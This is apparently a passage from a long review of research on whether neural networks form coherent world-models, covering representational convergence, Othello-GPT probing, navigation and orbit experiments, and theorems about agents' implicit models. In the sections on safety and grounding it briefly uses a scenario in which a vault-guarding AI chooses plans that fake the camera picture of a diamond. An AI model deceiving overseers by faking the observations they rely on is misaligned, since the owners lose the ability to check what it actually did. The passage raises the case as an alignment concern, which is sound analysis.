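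Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They also found that networks didn't agree on distances, even between close neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle, Plato's student.

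This doesn't undermine Huh and colleagues' main measurement, since they used nearest neighbours, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs. Two networks might both place wolves beside dogs but differ in how far they place either from a teapot.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, it connects all the inputs by the set of links with the shortest total length, and it finds that more capable networks share more of these links even after the correction. But most of these links join an input to its nearest neighbour. When Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement, such links made up about 88% of those that two networks shared, so the result mostly repeats the one about neighbours.

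### Whether the correction removes too much

The correction may have removed the evidence of wider convergence. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold τ closely follows the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that really matches best. Suppose two small networks have a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10. Two large networks have a best score of 0.50, but one pair of layers with a very high effective dimension raises their threshold to 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 for the small networks and 0.29 for the large ones, which reverses the trend.

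They tested this on four families of language models, using a scale where 1 means CKA always rises with model size and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers from the middle or end of the networks, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that wider convergence remains an open question.

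That conclusion is fair, but it isn't evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. With Huh and colleagues' method, which clips extreme values, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the nearest-neighbour trend can reverse.

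The networks differ in which things they represent as more alike, not only in scale. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve that could stretch or compress one network's distances to match the other's. The curve typically explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the disagreement than simple rescaling did.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data as well as the network, so the choice of test inputs also matters. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the agreement became stronger relative to chance. But the nearest neighbours of a beagle may be any animals among 256 images and may all be dogs among 16,384,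 and the networks agree much less often about these finer distinctions.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows whether two networks are related at all, but they could be related without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Training had made the models less alike. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs with the same designs but random weights scored 0.864. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours, 0.592 compared with 0.435.

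The nearest-neighbour scores can't be due to chance, which would give 5/799, or about 0.006, for the five neighbours used here. More likely, similar designs process the same text in similar ways. Even a random network may place two questions close together because they have similar lengths or endings.

This weakens the case for convergence among language models more than the case for convergence between language and vision models. There is little reason to expect an untrained vision model and an untrained language model to agree, since the pixels of a photograph share almost no surface features with the letters of its caption. Usama and Chang didn't test such pairs.

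Usama and Chang also found that trained models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions most got right (0.830). If models succeed by representing reality accurately, the Platonic hypothesis would imply the opposite. These scores are uncorrected and based on only about 200 questions each, but a nearest-neighbour measure showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks leave fewer options, but Usama and Chang offered the explanation only after seeing the result.

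The similarity was also mostly in the early stages of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity score was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to take in a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

All these experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026, and the Platonic hypothesis is mainly about what happens as systems improve. However, Usama and Chang found nearly the same gap between hard and easy questions in two models with about 70 billion parameters as in the smaller ones.

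### From shared pictures to safety

Networks could converge with each other without converging on human concepts. Wentworth treats human-compatibility as a separate claim, and comparing networks with each other doesn't test it. Colour provides some direct evidence for it. Language models trained only on text represent the differences between colours much as people perceive them, and Huh and colleagues cite work showing that larger models match human perception more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a broader test. If brains share the Platonic representation too, larger models and those trained on both text and images should match recordings of brain activity more closely.

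However, today's networks learn largely from text and photographs that people made. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as seen through human instruments and theories. This is reassuring for chatbot developers, because learning the concepts English speakers use helps a system predict English captions. It is less reassuring for developers of systems that learn mainly from protein structures or their own experiments. Huh and colleagues expect specialised systems to find shortcuts that may have little to do with reality, and accept that researchers' preference for humanlike AI may have produced some of the convergence.

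A more capable machine could also have natural concepts that people lack. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that we might be in the same position relative to an advanced AI. The machine's concepts might include all of ours, but we would have no word for some things its plans relied on.

Even a high similarity score between a machine and a person would reveal little about unusual cases, because the score is an average. If the two had identical neighbours for 999 inputs out of 1,000 and none in common for the last, they would score 0.999. A test that left out the unusual cases could miss the difference entirely, just as the robots of Solaria could get a perfect score on a test made up only of Solarians.

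Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose that seeing a dog puts someone's brain in a certain state, and so does seeing a horse in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake. To count the horse as an error, we need some other reason to think that the state means "dog". Similarity scores don't give us that reason, because they measure only how a network's states relate to each other. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network uses each state for.

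In the vault, a working camera and a faked one can produce the same picture of a diamond. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument doesn't apply here, because it requires each event to produce its own picture. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover the case either. If X₁ and X₂ are two halves of the video, you can tell from either half whether a diamond appears on the screen, but not whether one is in the room. When fakes are very rare, the two facts almost always coincide and the theorem may hold approximately, but it no longer helps once the vault's AI starts choosing plans that fake the picture.

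Two vision models shown the fake diamond would both group it with pictures of real diamonds, and so would a person. An owner who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would conclude that the diamond was safe.

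## The view that networks hold partial rules and no single picture

On the fourth view, many networks lack the single picture of the world that research on convergence compares between networks. A network can instead get the right answers by adding up the outputs of many simple local rules, each right only in some situations. It can even handle new situations by combining the rules in new ways. Researchers call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

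If a machine works like this, some questions about its beliefs have no answer. QT-1 had a theory about the dots outside the station, so one could ask whether the theory was true. A collection of rules for turning dials would contain no theory of the dots. The machine's failures may also be harder to predict. Someone who knows a machine's coherent but false picture can predict where it will fail, but a machine with only local rules can fail in any situation they don't cover, and nobody may have a list of those situations.

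### A board inside the Othello network

Much of the evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game played on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move.

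In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. It was given no rules, no board, and no information about which squares lie next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the experimenters removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games.

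*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that can hear two players call their moves but can't see the board. If the crow starts to call out legal moves itself, the natural explanation is that it is keeping track of the board.

Li and colleagues found that they could read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activations. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the probed network had random weights. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

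Linear probes at first misread more than 20% of squares because the experimenters had used the wrong categories, asking whether each square was black, white or empty. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that later researchers found the network represents squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for those categories worked well. The small ontology mismatch had made the network's accurate picture of the board look poor.

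Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models of different designs in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features, as the convergence view predicts.

### How the network works out the board

Finding the board inside the network doesn't show how the network calculates it. In 2024, researchers studying individual neurons found one that applies a specific rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies nowhere else on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Hundreds of other neurons each detect patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Some neurons respond mainly to how long the game has lasted, which is useful because the edges and corners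 are rarely legal early on. A person would learn one rule for trapping discs and use it everywhere. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a compact rule like that, but their best guess was that it has only these heuristics.

Othello-GPT may use partial rules because it has too few layers to update the board after every move, as a person does. Its eight layers allow only about eight calculations in sequence, and a game can have 59 moves to process. To work out which discs a move flips, the network needs their current colours, which depend on all the earlier flips, so it can't work through a long game one board at a time. Rules that are usually right, with others to correct them, might be close to the best method for a network with this design.

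A network may also contain a board that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes can read the board even from a network with one layer, but that only deeper networks use it to choose moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process in deeper networks as updating the board and then working out the legal moves from it.

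The usual error rate counts only the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probabilities that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. If the network picked moves in proportion to their probabilities, about one in fourteen would be illegal at that point. Linear probes on its activations can still distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which kind of rule a move has broken.

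Chawla and colleagues trained networks on pairs of games, including variants of Othello in which a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs or makes the trapped discs disappear. The networks mostly used one representation of the board for both games, whereas one might expect a pure collection of rules to split into separate collections when the games conflict. An edit to the activations that meant "this square is mine" in one game changed the network's moves in the other game nearly as effectively as the other game's own edit. The representations differed only where the rules conflicted, and a small mechanism in the middle layers controlled which rules applied. When the games were identical except for scrambled square names, the two sets of activation directions representing the board had a similarity of 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

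Together, these experiments suggest that Othello-GPT does have a picture of the board, which it updates using many local rules. Whether other networks have such a picture depends heavily on their training data.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network may nearly always pick a legal next step without representing the state it is in. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

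Two positions in this game can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a difference appears, so Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations. They use "compression" to mean that the network allows exactly the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. "Distinction" means that, when the sequences lead to different states, the continuations the network allows differ where the rules of the game say they should.

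They tried these tests on networks that gave directions in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network was trained only on the shortest route between two points, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. All three did very well on ordinary tests. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were possible, and 97% of those from the first network were the shortest available.

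The table compares the ordinary tests with the new ones. The fourth column gives the compression score. For the last column, the experimenters gave each direction a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal direction the network ranked lowest, as if the driver had met a detour.

| Training routes | Next direction legal | Probe finds the location | Same place, same continuations | Routes completed despite detours |
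|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained only on shortest routes completed just 66% of routes when each step had a 1% chance of a detour. Its training routes averaged about 38 directions, so roughly 68% of routes would have had no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). A single detour was apparently enough to make the network fail on most of the routes that had one. Because every training route was a shortest route, the network had no examples of how to return to one after a detour.

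Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Their method favoured the network by adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The maps still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random departures from an accurate map.

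These results are mixed evidence that an incoherent map makes a network fragile, though they are often taken as proof. Vafa and colleagues' main example of an incoherent map came from the network trained on random routes, which coped well with detours. It still completed 93% of routes when half its directions were replaced, and failed badly only when three-quarters were replaced, completing 51%. A network can evidently have a poor map overall and still be reliable over a wide range of conditions.

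The same tests gave opposite results for two Othello networks. The one that learned from random games scored 98% on compression and completed at least 96% of games legally, however often the experimenters replaced its moves with other legal ones. The other, which learned from about 140,000 championship games, scored 0% on compression and completed 5% of games legally when the experimenters replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones. Expert players reach only a small part of the possible positions, and rules that work there may not work elsewhere. But the championship network is weaker evidence than it looks, because its training games were far fewer as well as less varied.

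### The inductive bias probe

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipse and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not handle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network trained to predict sequences makes the same advance. They reasoned that people who understand a system can learn new facts about it from a few examples, and that how people generalise shows what they understand.

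Vafa and colleagues' method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises. "Inductive bias" means the kind of pattern a learner tends to adopt when several fit the examples. In one test, a marker moves along a line of five positions, which they call a lattice. The network receives only a list of instructions (left, right or stay), and the true state is the marker's position. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, and then see how it labels new lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

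Let s(x) be the state that a list x leads to, and let m(x) be the label that the fine-tuned network gives it. The two scores, before rescaling, are

R-IB = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) when s(x) = s(x′)],

D-IB = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) when s(x) ≠ s(x′)].

R-IB measures whether the network treats lists that lead to the same state alike. Two lists that both end at position 3 should always get the same label. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. Lists that end at positions 3 and 4 should often get different labels, because the experimenters chose each position's label independently. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

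On the five-position lattice, every network tested always chose a legal next instruction. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older type that processes a list one step at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's higher scores fit the explanation for Othello-GPT's local rules, since a running summary is a natural place to store a position.

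In Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, and one without any previous training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not improved either score. These scores cover a narrow part of the game, because they come from 210 short openings, all built by rearranging the moves that lead to one board. Another experiment shows that the network had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, the one that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. It also did better on two other questions about the board.

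### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then applied the inductive bias probe, in which the network had to learn simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

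They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers was applied to these predictions, and it found a different wrong law in each of five samples. In the second sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the experimenters replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses and distances, the program found Newton's law all five times.

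This task is harder than it sounds because the network could not have learned a planet's mass from any amount of data about orbits. A heavy planet feels a stronger pull than a light one but is also harder to move, and the two effects cancel out, so both would follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so a network that had learned the law of gravity could have worked out the force at the other points.

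They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That reading is probably too literal. They describe the samples as different galaxies, but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the fine-tuned network was the same throughout. If its predictions had followed any simple law, even a wrong one, the program should have found roughly the same formula each time. The five different formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law.

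### Why next-move training rewards a partial picture

Vafa and colleagues then looked at what the Othello networks were using instead of the full board. They fine-tuned networks to write out the board after a series of moves. The boards often contained mistakes, but the mistaken boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to find the next move.

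Training rewards these networks for predicting the next move, which does not always require knowing the whole board. In a random game, every legal move is equally likely. If V is the set of legal moves after a certain sequence, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/|V| and every other move zero. Two different boards with the same V have the same best prediction, so a network that confuses them loses nothing on that move. On the lattice, the marker can go left, go right or stay from positions 2, 3 and 4, and the set of legal instructions changes only at the two ends.

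The difference between positions 3 and 4 matters later, because after one step right from position 4, another is illegal. But a transformer can use the whole list of instructions for each prediction, so it can work out whether the marker has reached the end when that becomes relevant. Its training on the current step gives it little reason to keep an exact count.

To test this explanation, Vafa and colleagues divided the D-IB score in two. The transformer scored 0.63 on Othello boards with different legal moves and 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves, so it was more likely to treat boards as the same when their legal moves matched. All five types of network showed this pattern in both Othello and the lattice.

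If the training objective causes the problem, a different objective might reduce it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) proposes training networks to predict several steps at once. Two boards that allow the same next move often allow different moves two or three turns later, so this training should make the network more likely to represent them differently.

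The explanation also limits what the Othello results can prove. A network that mixes up two boards with the same legal moves may still have a consistent picture, only a coarser one than the experimenters had in mind. That picture is enough for choosing a legal move, but not for a new task such as counting discs.

### Kepler's picture and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed largely because of how its designers had set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from data which intervals were close together, and it learned this too badly to measure distance accurately, so it couldn't find a law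 that depends on the square of distance. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover positions from the trained network's symbols, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

More data helps with this, but using fewer intervals helps more. In experiments on a simple oscillation, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed

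1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2.

The other solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Small errors build up as the network predicts each position from the last, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it made better predictions than any version that used intervals.

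It still didn't learn Newton's law. What it learned depended on the context length, which is the number of past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one.

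Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because of how motion works. If the planet is at r₁ and was at r₀ one short time step Δt ago, its next position is approximately

2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network that has only r₀ and r₁ can't trace an ellipse through a hundred points, so it has to calculate the acceleration. With a hundred points, tracing the ellipse is an alternative, and it gives better predictions because errors in single points matter less.

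This weakens the orbit experiment as evidence that networks have no single picture. With better encoding, the network with a long context represented one coherent thing, the ellipse, and used it to make excellent predictions, though this wasn't the picture the physicists wanted. The network resembles the Micronesian navigators more than a notebook of copied courses. The experiment also shows that better predictions don't always come with a deeper picture, since the Keplerian network predicted better than the Newtonian one.

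The two models would give different predictions if, for example, a second star passed close to the planet and pulled it off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would work better in situations outside its training data.

Liu and colleagues' result also has limits. Every orbit in their dataset goes around a sun of the same mass. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions don't reveal that mass, so a network with a context of two couldn't have calculated the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also measured success with linear probes, which show that the force is present in the activations. Vafa and colleagues had asked whether the network uses such information when it learns something new, and a network could fail to do so even if probes find the force.

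### From small networks to current models

All these networks are small by current standards and learned a single task from artificial or very uniform data. There are good reasons to expect large language models to differ. They learn from text about many subjects, and the contrast between networks trained on random games and those trained on championship games suggests that varied data produces more coherent pictures. Othello-GPT also has to calculate the whole board within eight layers, whereas a large language model can write down the position after each move and use that text to calculate the next one.

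Tests of large models give some support to the view that they rely on partial rules, but the results date quickly. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two differently worded sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it allowed the same further clues for both in only 21% of cases. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet, with the force at ten points, and asked for the force at the other points. The answers were mostly poor, although Newton's law appears many times in the training data of models like these.

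The prompt in the second test didn't label the numbers as forces, so a model could have failed because it didn't recognise the problem. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have replaced all three. Vafa and colleagues couldn't use the full inductive bias probe on them, because it requires fine-tuning a model many times and the companies keep the weights private. The probe's scores for small networks therefore don't show how current models would score.

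Evidence from inside large models is also limited. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for world-models as growing at three levels: what models do, what probes can read from them, and what happens when experimenters change their internal states. But for the third level, its table lists two studies, both of Othello networks.

The same behaviour can often be explained by either a single internal picture or a set of partial rules. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) reports that large models choose what to teach much as they would if they were working out what the learner believes, but warns that a sufficiently rich set of heuristics could produce the same choices. A model could have learned the results of such reasoning from examples, just as someone who has practised a calculation often enough may no longer need to work it out.

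Long tasks are a better test because small inconsistencies are more likely to cause errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) suggests programming tasks that require a series of connected changes to several files. If an agent renames a function in one file and still uses the old name in another, the program breaks. An agent that reliably completes such tasks must keep track of the program in some way, though it can reread the files as it works and may not need to hold the whole program in its activations.

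Current language models can also write an explicit world-model as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five of them, and all five could produce working world-models of simple games. Of the 134 that passed the first checks, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The others mostly added structure that the reference didn't have, which isn't always a mistake, since there are often several reasonable ways to describe a game. In more open-ended situations, 10 of 11 world-models written by Claude included an element of chance, compared with 1 of 11 written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

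These programs count against the strongest version of the partial-rules view, because a system with only disconnected rules would struggle to write a consistent model of a game it had just read about. They also give little support to the idea that capable systems will settle on the same picture. But a language model that writes a coherent program for a game may still use quite different methods when it plays the game itself.

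## How much behaviour can reveal about a world-model

Any finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their sums so far have been right, and when someone asks them for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that in the past they may have meant something else by "plus", a function Kripke calls "quus":

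x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's function "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, every sum they have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If they meant quus all along, the consistent answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

More practice doesn't remove the problem, because one can always define a new quus that departs from addition just beyond the largest number tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic's doubt goes deeper than whether the evidence is sufficient, since the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind and still asks what fact makes it true that they meant addition. One candidate is the person's disposition to answer sums they haven't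 met yet. Kripke replies that some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, so a quus that departs from addition only at those numbers would fit the person's dispositions too.

Developers have an easier problem than Kripke's. A trained network has a definite output for 68 + 57 even if no one has run it on that sum, so a network that computes quus differs from one that adds, as Dennett's intentional stance also implies. But a developer who has tested only smaller numbers can't tell which network they have without more tests or an assumption about untested cases.

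### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A machine that computed quus would do badly at large sums. Good performance across a wide enough range of tasks rules out many such odd rules at once. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this idea. An agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that anyone can calculate the model from the agent's choices.

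The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. A world-model is a table of estimates of these probabilities, so it predicts the effects of actions as well as describing the current state.

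A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and a larger goal can allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

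If p is one of the true probabilities and p̂ is the estimate calculated from the agent's choices, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses a series of bets offered to the agent. Suppose a sticky door opens 35% of the time when a robot pushes it. Experimenters give the robot the goal of raising one arm and then pushing the door 20 times, closing it whenever it opens. If the robot raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the likelier alternative, and the arm it raises reveals its choice. The experimenters repeat this for every r from 0 to 20.

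The door has about a 42% chance of opening at most 6 times and about a 60% chance of opening at most 7 times. A perfect robot will therefore bet on "more than r" until r reaches 7, and on "at most r" from then on. Dividing 7 by 20 gives an estimate of 35%, which happens to be exact. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. The experimenters can fill in the whole table by repeating the procedure for every action in every state.

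Each push adds two steps to the goal (pushing the door and getting the right result), and raising an arm adds one, so the 20 pushes make a goal of depth 41. At that depth, the theorem guarantees that the estimate for a perfect robot is within 11 percentage points of the truth. Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 at a tenth of the best possible rate has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101. If the true probability is one half, the error in both cases is at most about 7 percentage points.

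The guarantee is weak for rare events, which may include the accidents that an agent's owners care about most. If pushing the door breaks it one time in a thousand, the estimate implied by a perfect agent's behaviour at depth 101 could be more than five times too high. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limits on its depth or success rate need not learn such unlikely transitions.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

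Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without revealing anything about these probabilities. Suppose the robot's only other action is to press a button that always opens the door. If its goal is for the door to be open at the next step, it should press the button. If its goal is for the door to stay closed, it should push, because pushing sometimes fails. Both choices would be right whether pushing opened the door 10% or 90% of the time, so an observer can't infer the true figure of 35% from them.

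To choose an action, the robot only has to identify which one better serves its immediate purpose, but to bet on the results of 20 pushes, it has to estimate how often pushing works. Accurate prediction of the next step can likewise be weak evidence of a deeper model, because the prediction may not require one. In the orbit experiments, a network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

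### Agents that are good at only some things

The theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well at every goal up to a certain depth, but real agents do badly at some goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is imperfect and reacts only to its current state, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small set of goals, like the bets about the door. They also tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

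Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly perfect route. It behaved erratically and often went round in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An agent can evidently have a poor model of part of the maze and still do well at any task that avoids that part. But these agents planned their routes with an explicit table built from random exploration, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a network without one.

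To certify a transition, the tester has to know its true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method can't certify knowledge that only the agent has. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. Someone who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent has a false model or has an accurate one and plans badly.

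*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the environment. Oddly, the second extension covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent only has to choose the right bet at the start. It could then wander at random until it had pushed the door 20 times, without ever detecting that it had done so.

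This works because the experimenters define the goals by what really happens. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent need not know the underlying world. The owner of the diamond vault, for example, judges plans by what the camera shows. Even if an AI always kept a diamond on the screen, the theorem would not imply that it had any model of where the diamond was.

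### Grounding and predictability

Often nobody can offer an agent a long series of bets. A hospital that wants to know what its AI will do when conditions change may have only records of what the AI prescribed and what happened to the patients. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much such records can reveal.

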